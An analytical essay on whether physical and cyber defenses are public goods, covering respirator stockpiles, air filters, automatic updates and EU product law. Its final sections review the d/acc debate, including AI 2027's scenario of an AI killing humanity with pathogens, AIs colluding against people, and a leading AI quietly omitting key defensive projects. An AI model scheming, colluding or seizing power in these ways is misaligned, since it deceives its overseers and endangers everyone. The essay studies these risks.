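Some authors say cybersecurity as a whole is a public good and that the state should therefore organize it. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that cybersecurity has the same economics as public health, in which governments pay for vaccination and track diseases, and proposes a federal "Cyber Public Health System" for the United States. The next table shows whether the claim holds for the main defenses in both fields.

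| Defense | Who benefits | Will people buy too little? | Does a lone adopter gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator, for the air its wearer inhales | Mostly the wearer, and the people the wearer would have infected | Somewhat, in an epidemic | Yes, except at extreme exposure |
| Source control | People near an infected wearer | Yes, by a lot | Almost nothing |
| Air cleaning in a shared room | Everyone in the room | Yes, especially in large groups | Yes, if they spend a lot of time there |
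| Home clean room | The household | Not by much; cost and difficulty are bigger obstacles | Yes, while supplies and services last |
| Pooled sequencing | Everyone who can see and act on the results | Yes, almost completely | No |
| Passkey | Mostly the account's owner, and contacts whom a hijacker might defraud | Slightly | Yes |
| Patching | The device's owner, and anyone whom attackers could reach through the device | Yes, especially for routers and shared networks | Yes, but less among unpatched machines |
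| Verified component | Everyone who uses the software | Yes, unless one supplier has many paying customers | Users do; a volunteer developer bears most of the cost |

Only pooled sequencing and verified open-source code are clearly public goods, once someone has published the results or the code. They are also the defenses a person acting alone is least able to supply.

Shared air cleaning is a public good only for the people in the room, and whoever controls the door can keep others out. A respirator is a private good, but wearing one also helps others. Passkeys and home clean rooms are also mostly private goods.

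A defense can protect other people without being a public good. Vaccination does this, but each dose goes to one person, and a clinic can refuse to give it. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* reaches its broader conclusion by treating any benefit to others as a sign of a public good. Such benefits can justify public support, but they don't mean that a person who buys the defense alone is wasting money. The paper's case is much stronger for tracking threats than for defenses people use on their own accounts and devices.

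In the models in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, people divide their money between protection, which is a public good, and "self-insurance," which reduces only their own losses. A backup is an example of self-insurance because it works equally well whether or not anyone else has one. People can buy the wrong mix of the two even if they spend the right amount overall.

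The public-good view also doesn't predict that people may spend too much on protection. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), each organization's defenses push attackers toward others, so organizations overspend on their own security. The paper also argues, by analogy rather than from the model, that they will spend too little on combining their warning signs, which would help all of them detect attacks. If both claims are right, moving some money from private defenses to shared detection would help everyone.

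A single purchase can protect both the buyer and other people. Someone who buys a valveless respirator for self-protection also provides source control, because the mask filters the air they breathe out. This works best with a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, because people who don't know they are infected still wear the mask to protect themselves. Once they know, they lose that selfish reason and will wear it only out of concern for others or because a rule requires it.

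## How have protective measures reached whole populations?

A software supplier can protect nearly all its users within weeks, because copying an update costs almost nothing and users don't have to install it themselves. Physical protection usually spreads more slowly, because somebody has to make, pay for and deliver every respirator or purifier, and demand tends to collapse soon after an emergency ends.

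| Route | Example | Reach | Time taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Cloth masks in the US, 2020 | 76% of adults who left home | About six weeks | Very little |
| Nonprofit | Free web certificates | 192 million websites | About four years | $3.35 million a year by 2020 |
| Supplier default | Chrome browser updates, 2009 | 97% of active users | Three weeks | No charge to users |
| Product law | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most new connected products sold in the EU | Three years from entry into force | About 2% of the industry's sales |
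| Building law | Swiss shelters | About one place per resident | Over 40 years | Building owners pay |

### Volunteers, charities and markets

On April 3, 2020, the CDC advised Americans to wear cloth face coverings in public. In CDC surveys of adults who had left home in the past week, about 62% said they wore one within days of the advice, and 76% did by mid-May. Many people sewed their own. Adoption was very fast, but a cloth mask protects its wearer much less than a respirator does.

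Home-made air filters followed that August, when the engineer Richard Corsi proposed the box-fan design and Jim Rosenthal, who ran a filter company, built the first one. Volunteers later made them for schools. Nobody appears to have counted how many people use them. The parts are ordinary hardware, so builders didn't have to wait for a new factory, but they had to compete with other buyers, and many shops sold out of box fans and filters when wildfire smoke covered the US West Coast in September.

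People couldn't make N95s at home, and the United States ran out of them almost immediately. *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020) reported in April that the Strategic National Stockpile was sending out its last protective equipment. According to a National Academies workshop summary, many companies and hospitals had no reserves, and some of the federal stock was past its shelf life. The manufacturer 3M took until the end of 2020 to raise its American output from about 22 million respirators a month to 95 million. Sixteen million critical workers using one a day would need 480 million a month.

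Volunteers helped distribute protective equipment. Emergency physicians founded Get Us PPE in March 2020, recruited more than 200 volunteers within days and delivered millions of donated items to hospitals and nursing homes. Project N95's *About the Project* reports that the nonprofit distributed more than 37 million items, including tests, in nearly four years. That is about two items per critical worker, which was valuable to the people who received them but far too little to supply a country.

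The market then shrank again. A speaker at another National Academies workshop said that after American regulators allowed certain foreign respirators in April 2020, large numbers of cheap Chinese ones arrived and domestic manufacturers couldn't compete. Project N95 closed at the end of 2023. A country that relies on buying respirators when a pandemic starts may therefore face the same shortage.

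### Free certificates and automatic updates

To set up an encrypted connection with a browser, a website needs a certificate proving that it controls its address. Site owners used to buy certificates and install them by hand. In late 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free. Its software checks that the applicant controls the address, issues a certificate valid for 90 days and lets the site renew it automatically.

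The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 39% when Let's Encrypt opened to the public to 81% by early 2020, without users having to do anything. By then Let's Encrypt had 13 staff and served about 192 million websites for $3.35 million a year, or less than two cents per site. Free certificates from other companies also contributed to the increase, and from 2018 Chrome gave site owners a reason to switch by labeling unencrypted sites "not secure."

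Automatic updates work in a similar way, except that the supplier changes the user's device. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared how quickly users of different browsers moved to new versions. Three weeks after a release, 97% of active Chrome users had the new version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated silently, while the others required users to do more. The browsers also had different kinds of users, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

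### What rules can do

In 2023, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers published ASHRAE 241, a standard for how much clean air a building should supply per person when infection risk is high. Outdoor air, filtered air and air treated with germicidal light all count toward the total. The rate is 54 cubic meters an hour per person in an office and 72 in a classroom. A class of 25 would need 1,800 cubic meters an hour, or 9 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) in a 200-cubic-meter room. Two home-made filter units could supply that much.

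Owners can ignore the standard unless a government, contract or building code requires it. Patel and colleagues think gradual adoption could greatly improve the air in many buildings. But under the standard, buildings need this extra air only when infection risk is high. Owners who haven't installed the equipment by then will have to compete with other buyers for it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most products that connect to other devices or networks, including phones, routers and software. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities and provide free security updates, generally for at least five years. Where automatic updates make sense, they must be on by default and easy to turn off.

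The law entered into force in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, and do not apply to products that reach the market before then unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. A router bought in December 2026 may therefore still end up unsupported.

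The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion in a market with sales of €1,485 billion, and that the law would reduce the cost of security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The benefit is much harder to estimate than the cost, because it depends on how many attacks the law prevents.

### Shelters in Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland and Finland have come closest to giving everyone physical protection. A Swiss law of 1963 required property owners to build shelters, and the country now has about nine million places, roughly one per resident. An owner who doesn't build one usually pays a fee toward public shelters. Finland has about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Most are in the basements of larger buildings, which are legally required to have them.

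Adding shelters to new buildings spread the cost over decades and avoided difficult work on old ones. The shelters also have everyday uses, such as storage, parking and sports. But this approach would be far too slow for a country that started during a crisis.

The shelters mainly protect people from bombs, fallout and chemical weapons. Many have filtered ventilation, which could also remove airborne pathogens, but designers planned for stays of hours or days. A shelter with old filters and no food would not get a family through a year of outdoor contamination. Even if every shelter worked perfectly, the two countries' shelters could protect only about 0.2% of the world's population.

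### The price of equipping critical workers

For their fast scenario, Patel and colleagues propose one valveless elastomeric half-mask for each of 16 million critical workers, plus air cleaners for their workplaces. They estimate the number of air cleaners in three steps:

1. If each worker has 100 square meters of floor space and the ceilings are 3 meters high, the workplaces contain 16 million × 100 × 3 = 4.8 billion cubic meters of air.
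2. Supplying 2.5 eACH takes 4.8 billion × 2.5 = 12 billion cubic meters of clean air an hour.
3. A home-made unit delivers about 1,200 cubic meters an hour, so the workplaces need 12 billion / 1,200 = 10 million units.

| | Within one year | Over three to five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million respirators | $800 million, at $50 each | $400 million, at $25 each |
| 10 million air cleaners | $1 billion, at $100 each | $500 million, at $50 each |
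| Total | $1.8 billion | $900 million |
| Per worker | $113 | $56 |

Waiting until the last year doubles the price because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. The figures don't include storage or replacing expired stock.

Ten million units may be more than the workers need. The target of 2.5 eACH is based on a crowded room with one infectious person per 10 cubic meters, but the volume calculation allows 300 cubic meters per worker. If every worker were infectious and spent 130 eight-hour days at work, the formula behind the target would require 1,040 × 10,000 / 40,000 = 260 cubic meters of clean air per worker per hour, regardless of room size. About 3.5 million units could supply that. Hospitals full of infectious patients and workplaces where people took their masks off would need more, so ten million units would provide a useful margin.

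Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has proposed stockpiling 30 million respirators for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, about a third less than RAND's bulk price of $25, at which the stockpile would cost $750 million. The larger stockpile would help if more than 16 million workers turn out to be critical, and it would still be cheap compared with the damage from a severe pandemic.

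Disposable masks would cost more than elastomeric ones for the same job. Giving 16 million workers one N95 a day for 130 days would take about 2.1 billion masks and cost $1 billion to $2.1 billion. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that an elastomeric mask could last six months of use without a filter change.

Snyder-Beattie also gave a shelf life of 20 years, much longer than RAND's estimates. Replacing RAND's 16 million respirators would cost an average of $20 million a year if done every 20 years, but $80 million a year if done every five. Governments should ask for evidence that old masks and filters still work before they plan on a 20-year shelf life.

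Delivery and fitting also take a lot of preparation. Patel and colleagues recommend buying enough equipment to fit-test all 16 million workers within a week. If each test takes 15 minutes and each station runs ten hours a day, that would take about 57,000 stations. Snyder-Beattie said that one elastomeric model fits 90% of faces on the first try without training. If so, 1.6 million workers would still need another size or model, and they might not know it without a test.

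### What governments and charities have bought

No government appears to have announced a stockpile of elastomeric respirators for all its civilian critical workers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the American stockpile at about 540 million N95s in 2022. If each worker used one a day, that would last 50 million essential workers less than 11 days, or about 34 days using RAND's lower figure of 16 million workers. Many states have been discarding masks they bought in 2020 as they expire and storage costs become harder to justify.

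The federal stockpile tried out valveless elastomeric masks in 2021, but Patel and colleagues could not tell from public information whether it still holds any. They found no portable air cleaners among its published contents. Armed forces continue to buy respirators for themselves. Avon Technologies' *European FM50 Order* (2025), for example, announces a European order worth about $20.6 million for military gas masks and filters.

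Philanthropists have started to fill the gap for civilians. Coefficient Giving supports ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical infrastructure workers. When Snyder-Beattie spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, the planned respirator nonprofit still needed a leader. By July 2026 Coefficient Giving had recommended a grant for ProEquip's general costs, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), which doesn't give the amount. ProEquip does not appear to have published how many respirators it has bought, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to 30 million. The same newsletter mentions Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections. The money would be enough to buy RAND's respirators, but the fund has a much broader purpose.

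American biodefense budgets have changed little. The administration proposed large cuts for 2026, including about $361 million from the agency that develops drugs and vaccines against biological threats, but Congress rejected them. ASPR (2026), the office that runs the national stockpile, reports that the drug and vaccine agency's budget instead rose from $1.015 billion in fiscal year 2025 to $1.05 billion in 2026. Project BioShield, which buys finished medicines and vaccines, rose from $825 million to $850 million, and the stockpile from $980 million to $1 billion. Pandemic influenza funding fell from $315 million to $308 million.

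The stockpile's extra $20 million would buy 800,000 respirators at $25 each, or 5% of RAND's total of 16 million. Buying all 16 million would cost $400 million, or 40% of one year's stockpile budget. This looks affordable over several years, but the same budget also has to cover medicines and vaccines. For much of the 2010s, anthrax vaccine alone took nearly half of it.

Stockpiles also need maintenance. Many N95s have a shelf life of five years, according to CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*. In November 2026 NIOSH, the government institute that certifies respirators, published advice on checking old ones. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) says the suggested steps include taking 40 at random from each production lot and running three laboratory tests. A national stockpile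 with a million masks from one lot can easily spare 40, but a clinic with 400 would have to send away a tenth of its supply.

### People who can't afford protection, can't install it or don't want it

Markets exclude people who can't pay, and the other routes fail different people.

| Route | Can't afford it | Can't install or use it | Doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or making a device | Goes without unless someone donates one | Needs help from family or volunteers | Can refuse |
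| Free certificates | Pays nothing extra | The web host usually does the work | Visitors rarely notice |
| Automatic updates | Pays nothing until support ends, then needs a new device | Has little to do | Can often delay them or turn them off |
| Rules for buildings or products | May pay through higher rents or prices | The owner or maker does the work | May have no practical way to refuse |
| State provision | Usually pays only through taxes | Depends on delivery, training and fit | Can leave a mask in a drawer, but not avoid the tax |

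Charities can help some people who can't afford masks. The Canadian shop EBSECan sells respirators and air filters and uses the proceeds to send free masks to people in need. Governments can reach more people. In January 2022, the United States began giving away 400 million N95s from its stockpile through pharmacies and health centers, slightly more than one per person. *Masks via Mail* (Watney, 2022) proposed regularly mailing N95s to every home through the system that had delivered free Covid tests. This would help people who can't easily get to a pharmacy, but they wouldn't receive a fit test with the mask.

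Stockpiles for critical workers leave out most of the population. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that a government could buy a mask for everyone if the price fell to $10, or 50 cents per person per year over 20 years. For 340 million Americans, that would be $3.4 billion up front, or $170 million a year over the same period. The annual figure is 1.7% of the $10 billion that the country spends each year on missile defense, though Snyder-Beattie put it at 1%. If the masks lasted only five years, the annual cost would be four times as high. Young children would still need a different design.

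Personal devices are the easiest protective measures to refuse, while cleaning the air in a shared room affects everyone there. Filters mostly add noise and drafts, but far-UVC lamps and glycol vaporizers also expose everyone in the room to light or vapor, including people who never agreed to it. A school that can't get everyone's consent would find filters easier to adopt.

### Who keeps control?

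People who keep a respirator at home control it themselves. No supplier can switch it off, and a fault in one household's mask doesn't affect the neighbors. Owners still depend on a manufacturer for new filters, and a design flaw could affect every mask of the same model.

A central stockpile can fail everyone at once if it is empty, expired or slow to deliver. In the United States, a state has to request supplies, the federal government approves the request, and the state then decides who gets them. Patel and colleagues point out that reserving respirators for critical workers would require new legislation or an executive order. They also suggest local stockpiles, for example by requiring hospitals to keep 100 days of respiratory protection on site. Local stocks are less likely to fail together, but each one needs storage, testing and someone to keep track of it.

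Web certificates are centralized too, though website owners keep their own private keys and can switch to another issuer. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug that affected about three million certificates. Industry rules required it to revoke them all within days, but it left more than a million in place to avoid breaking websites. A shutdown of Let's Encrypt would disrupt websites more slowly than a mass revocation, because sites usually renew about 30 days before a certificate expires, and most would have several weeks to find another issuer.

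Automatic updates give the supplier the most control, and a mistake can spread before anyone can react. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals. Customers could delay new versions of the main program but not this type of update. Attackers can also use the update system. In 2020 up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update in which Russian spies had hidden malicious code.

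Turning off automatic updates would still be a poor response for most people. Suppliers can instead send each update to a small group first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The drawback is that everyone else gets the update later, which matters more now that attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours.

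## Should a society rely on widely distributed defense?

Widely distributed defenses are a good basis for protection against small groups of attackers, although someone still has to limit the number of attacks. They are less adequate against a hostile state. They might prevent a sudden defeat by a superhuman AI, but people would probably also need a trustworthy AI of similar strength on their side.

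The best-known case for relying on widely distributed defense is d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that favor defense without concentrating power. Buterin introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). In a July 2025 essay, he applied it to AI 2027, the scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered the essay point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where other AI researchers joined the discussion.

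### The argument for d/acc

The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential," which means speeding up some technologies more than others. Taken together, the three essays rest on three premises:

1. Passive defenses, such as clean air and secure software, can blunt an attack even if nobody has identified the attacker.
2. An attacker can capture a central defense, and a single mistake can disable it everywhere.
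3. Useful AI will spread widely enough for defenders to keep up with attackers.

Buterin concludes that societies should put more of their effort into protecting potential victims, or "armor the sheep," and rely less on hunting down every attacker.

To illustrate the first premise, *d/acc* describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when they hear the beep and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. Even if those people infected nobody, clean air would first have to bring R below 2.5, because the other 40% would keep spreading the virus (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). That is realistic for the original Covid virus, whose R0 was about 2.79. A virus as contagious as measles would need a sixfold reduction from clean air alone, which is impossible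 unless at least 83% of transmission happens in cleaned spaces.

Buterin's evidence for the second premise comes mostly from Covid. Governments funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. The WHO's delay is the most convincing example, since the origin of the virus is still in dispute. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 may be a better one.

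Splitting a defense into independent parts makes total failure much less likely but partial failure more likely. Suppose a national system has a 10% chance of failing in an attack, and that its failure would leave everyone unprotected. If ten regions run independent systems with the same 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 65%. This is a good trade for electricity or hospital computers, where the damage can stay in one region. It is less attractive for a contagious disease, which can spread from the region that failed to the other nine.

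Buterin also favors distributed defense for a political reason. He argues that free governments are more likely to survive where defending is easy, because where attacking is easy, people will accept a powerful protector who may then stay in power permanently. Switzerland is his main example, though a slightly awkward one, since its shelters were built under a national law.

### Buterin's own conditions

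Buterin says his defenses would work against the AI in AI 2027 only under three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack and disable every region's defenses at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody prepares. Buterin adds that saving more than "a small community of hobbyists" requires collective measures.

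A small prepared minority might be easy to find. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, guesses that fewer than 1% of people would own serious protection, and suggests that a hostile AI could keep a list of them and attack them separately. Protection would be much less useful for identifying them if nearly every building had it.

D/acc also includes some highly centralized measures. One is a way to pause AI development by cutting the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Buterin considers this a stopgap, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

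*d/acc* also proposes making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. This would give the owner of an unpatched server a reason to care about the damage it could do to strangers. Liability would be much less effective against owners who can't pay, and Buterin admits that militaries are largely beyond the reach of such lawsuits.

Somebody also has to pay for defenses that anyone can use for free. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that safety is often an undersupplied public good and that Buterin's first essay doesn't say how to change the market. *D/acc* partly answers this with new funding methods, including quadratic funding, which rewards projects for having many donors. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations,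 so it gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each but only $100 if one person gives $100.

Buterin acknowledges that this can turn into a popularity contest in which little-known but essential software gets nothing. Sewage sequencing and the proofs behind a compression library would probably go unfunded for the same reason. He has since proposed that jurors compare pairs of projects and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to thousands of others, but the essay presents no evidence that this would fund defenses well.

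### Is surviving the first strike enough?

In AI 2027's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens, waits until they have infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors. Buterin thinks clean air, constant testing and sequencing would spoil this plan, though his argument excludes mirror life and mosquito-sized killer drones.

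Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular plan if a friendly AI helped, and he suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in the scenario. But he objects that preventing a quick, total victory is much easier than winning the war. France might have a power grid and networks that no AI could hack, but it would still face an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies together.

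Local control of physical security is supposed to prevent such an army from having a single commander. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden doubts that local police could hold out against a national military, but suggests that different companies' AIs could run different military units. Kokotajlo replies that the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the race with China and because officials in the scenario already trust the leading AI.

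Buterin argues that defenses could deter an AI that is already powerful, because it may decide not to attack if the attack has a high chance of even partly failing. Suppose the AI values complete victory at 1, a failed attack at 0 and continued waiting at W. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is greater than W. An AI that could get 90% of what it wanted by waiting (W = 0.9) would hold back if the attack had more than a 10% chance of failing. If it expected its developers to replace it soon, W might be only 0.1, and the chance of failure would have to exceed 90% to deter it.

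Deterrence is therefore most reliable against an AI that already has a comfortable position. But it leaves that AI in place and able to keep gaining strength. The extra time helps people only if their defenses improve faster than the AI's ability to overcome them.

### Who would build the defensive AI?

Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. Kokotajlo doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. In his 2028 scenario, the leading companies buy, absorb or crush their rivals, and even a six-month lead is probably too large for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

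The AI researcher Tom Davidson replies that a six-month delay matters little when installing physical infrastructure and taking over the world both take years. His argument holds if defenders start early, but filters that take three years to install won't help against an attack two years away, even when the defenders have better AI.

Davidson also thinks Buterin's argument is a reason not to merge all AI projects into one, and that it makes it much less worrying if only one company solves alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend). Four companies with independent 30% chances of success would have a 76% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.7⁴), but the companies' chances aren't independent. Abram Demski, another commenter, notes that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the same flaw could appear in all of them.

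The leading AI might also neglect the defenses that could stop it. Kokotajlo imagines it running several impressive defensive projects while leaving out the few that matter. Davidson suggests the company could ask the AI for the 50 best projects, have human experts write their own list, and investigate if the AI's list lacked an excellent idea from theirs. This test would be sensible while experts can still recognize the best ideas. Davidson doubts a company would make the effort, and Kokotajlo expects most of its leaders to trust the AI by then.

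Events in 2026 give the third premise mixed support. Capable AI has spread widely, but the attacker behind August's print-management campaign also benefited from that, and volunteer developers may still lack access to the best models. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that general hostility to open models is risky. Another commenter, Yonathan Arbel, objects that people already remove safeguards from these models, and that the next breakthrough might not need much computing power.

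### Would separate AIs stay opposed?

If several companies build superhuman AIs and none of the AIs is trustworthy, having more than one may not protect anybody. Finnveden expects such AIs to cooperate against people and divide what they gain. Davidson asks why they would work together, since any one of them could expose the plot for a reward. A commenter, GideonF, adds that an AI might prefer 80% of future resources from a deal with humanity to a three-way split with two other AIs.

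Whether AIs would accept such an offer depends partly on whether they could rely on it. Davidson thinks people have an advantage because they can use courts and contracts, while an AI that is already lying to people gives its partners little reason to trust it. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, replies that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its side.

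Finnveden supports offering AIs deals but doesn't think they reliably prevent a takeover. He puts the chance that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources below 50%, even if doing so would work. The AIs could also arrange their takeover so that each kept some power over the others, and then they wouldn't need to trust each other. And people might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth.

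Davidson eventually accepts that superintelligent AIs would become good at making useful deals and that people might not. He still thinks a few people could make a credible offer, especially to an AI that would be satisfied with a small share. That seems plausible for AIs only somewhat more capable than people, because an expert could check the evidence these AIs gave against each other. Such offers are a poor basis for long-term safety, because they have to keep working as the AIs improve.

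### Do societies prepare in advance?

Before reading Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, criticized the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why, if defenses usually came first, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions appeared. He added that even after Covid, governments didn't shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses against the next pandemic.

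The record on physical protection against disease mostly supports him, since even the 2020 shortage of respirators doesn't appear to have led any government to stockpile reusable ones for all its civilian critical workers. But Switzerland built shelters for a war that never reached it, and browser makers set up automatic updates that now protect people from flaws nobody has found yet. Societies seem able to prepare early when a law spreads the cost over decades or when one supplier can protect everyone cheaply, but neither has been true of respirators and air filters.

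A persuasive AI could make preparation even less likely by convincing people that they don't need it. Buterin proposes giving people a local AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read. If time is short, he thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and programmers might be enough. Kokotajlo objects that in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. His objection is strong if the local AI has to outwit a superintelligence, but much weaker if it only has to catch ordinary scams and propaganda.

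### Threats that armor can't stop

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued progress will eventually produce one unless the world changes a great deal. By destruction he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

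Bostrom argues that a world is exposed in this way when states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, when no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and when people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would do so. If any of them could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, respirators and software updates would not protect people from it.

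Reducing the number of people willing to attack might do little to lower the risk. Suppose a new weapon could destroy civilization if enough people used it, and the number required is somewhere between one and a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only 0.3 of the six factors of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), so it lowers the risk by about five percentage points. Cutting the number tenfold, or making each attack a tenth as likely to succeed, lowers it by about 17 percentage points. Policing and passive defense would both have to be extremely effective to make a large difference.

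Bostrom argues that states could stop individuals from using some black-ball technologies only with extremely effective surveillance. He describes a "freedom tag," a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, while AI looked for suspicious activity and alerted officers. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A technology that gives states a strong incentive to strike first would require some form of global governance. Surveillance and global governance take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so starting once the danger is obvious may be too late.

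Buterin objects that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. Bostrom recognizes a similar danger from people, since surveillance could help a tyrant stay in power and a world government could fail everyone at once. He doesn't conclude that the world should build either, and he considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question.

Bostrom and Buterin give much of the same practical advice. Bostrom has argued since 2002 for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and gives better air filters as an example. Unlike Buterin, he expects such technologies to cover only some threats, perhaps temporarily. Nothing so far rules out a weapon that has no defense, and Buterin's d/acc could only slow the arrival of one. Airborne pathogens don't appear to be such a weapon, because filters can stop them.

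### What happens when both sides invest more?

An equal increase in spending can help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a simple model of software flaws. A program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

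usable flaws, as long as neither side's number exceeds N. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has found, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has already fixed more and more of the flaws the attacker finds. This fits Buterin's view that AI may benefit attackers in the short term and developers in the long term. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, so the long-term benefit also depends on developers finding flaws faster than they add them.

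If an attacker and a defender use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws. This helps the defender, who fixes the flaws that both have found. An attacker with the same model is also likely to miss whatever the defender missed.

Defense eventually wins in this model because the defender can cover every weak point, and a fully covered point is safe. In missile defense, by contrast, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more, because the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, then on average two missiles get through when ten are fired at ten interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 are fired at 100.

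Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Filters resemble the software case in that the number of indoor spaces is finite and a filter works against airborne pathogens that nobody has invented yet. Tests and vaccines are more like interceptors, since each new pathogen may need its own. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that spreads through food, water or insects. More investment is therefore likely to favor defenders against airborne disease, but this is much less certain for other routes.

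### Small groups, states and superhuman AI

D/acc is most convincing against small groups, which can usually infect only a limited number of people directly and have to rely on the disease to spread. If n people are infected at the start and R stays below 1, the total number of infections averages n/(1 − R). With an R of 0.8, an attack that infects 100 people leads to about 500 cases on average, including the first 100. The defense works equally well whether or not the authorities knew about the attackers. Policing, by contrast, has to succeed against each group separately, and restrictions on dangerous AI models will lose much of their effect once similar models run on a laptop.

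Catching attackers is still worthwhile. Kokotajlo points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. The two approaches also reinforce each other. If the police stop 90% of attempts and passive defenses defeat 90% of the rest, only 1% succeed. Until clean air is common enough that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers may provide most of the protection against biological attacks. Passive defenses are further along in cybersecurity, where ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-driven attacks that the British cyber agency saw in the autumn of 2026.

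A state can study a country's defenses, attack through several routes at once and tamper with the supply of filters or software updates, as Russian spies did with SolarWinds updates. *d/acc* treats militaries as the likeliest source of an AI catastrophe and notes that safety laws usually exempt them. But a state has its own cities and people to lose, and a contagious weapon could spread back to them, so a real chance of failure should deter a state more than a suicidal group. Distributed defense would make an attack less tempting, but a country would still need intelligence services, armed forces and treaties.

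Partial progress toward defense might even leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, but an intermediate balance is worse for them than one that strongly favors attack, because it leads them to spend heavily on arms and makes any war large. The result concerns weapons that states can use against each other, so it is a weak argument against air filters, which don't threaten anyone.

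Against a superhuman AI, the argument for widely distributed defense depends on conditions that people may not be able to ensure. Such an AI could infect a million people directly, which would lead to about five million cases in total at an R of 0.8, and it could then repeat the attack. It could also release a dozen pathogens. Even if the defenses had an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, they would have only a 28% chance of stopping all twelve. The AI could also attack power, water and communications while people were sheltering from the disease.

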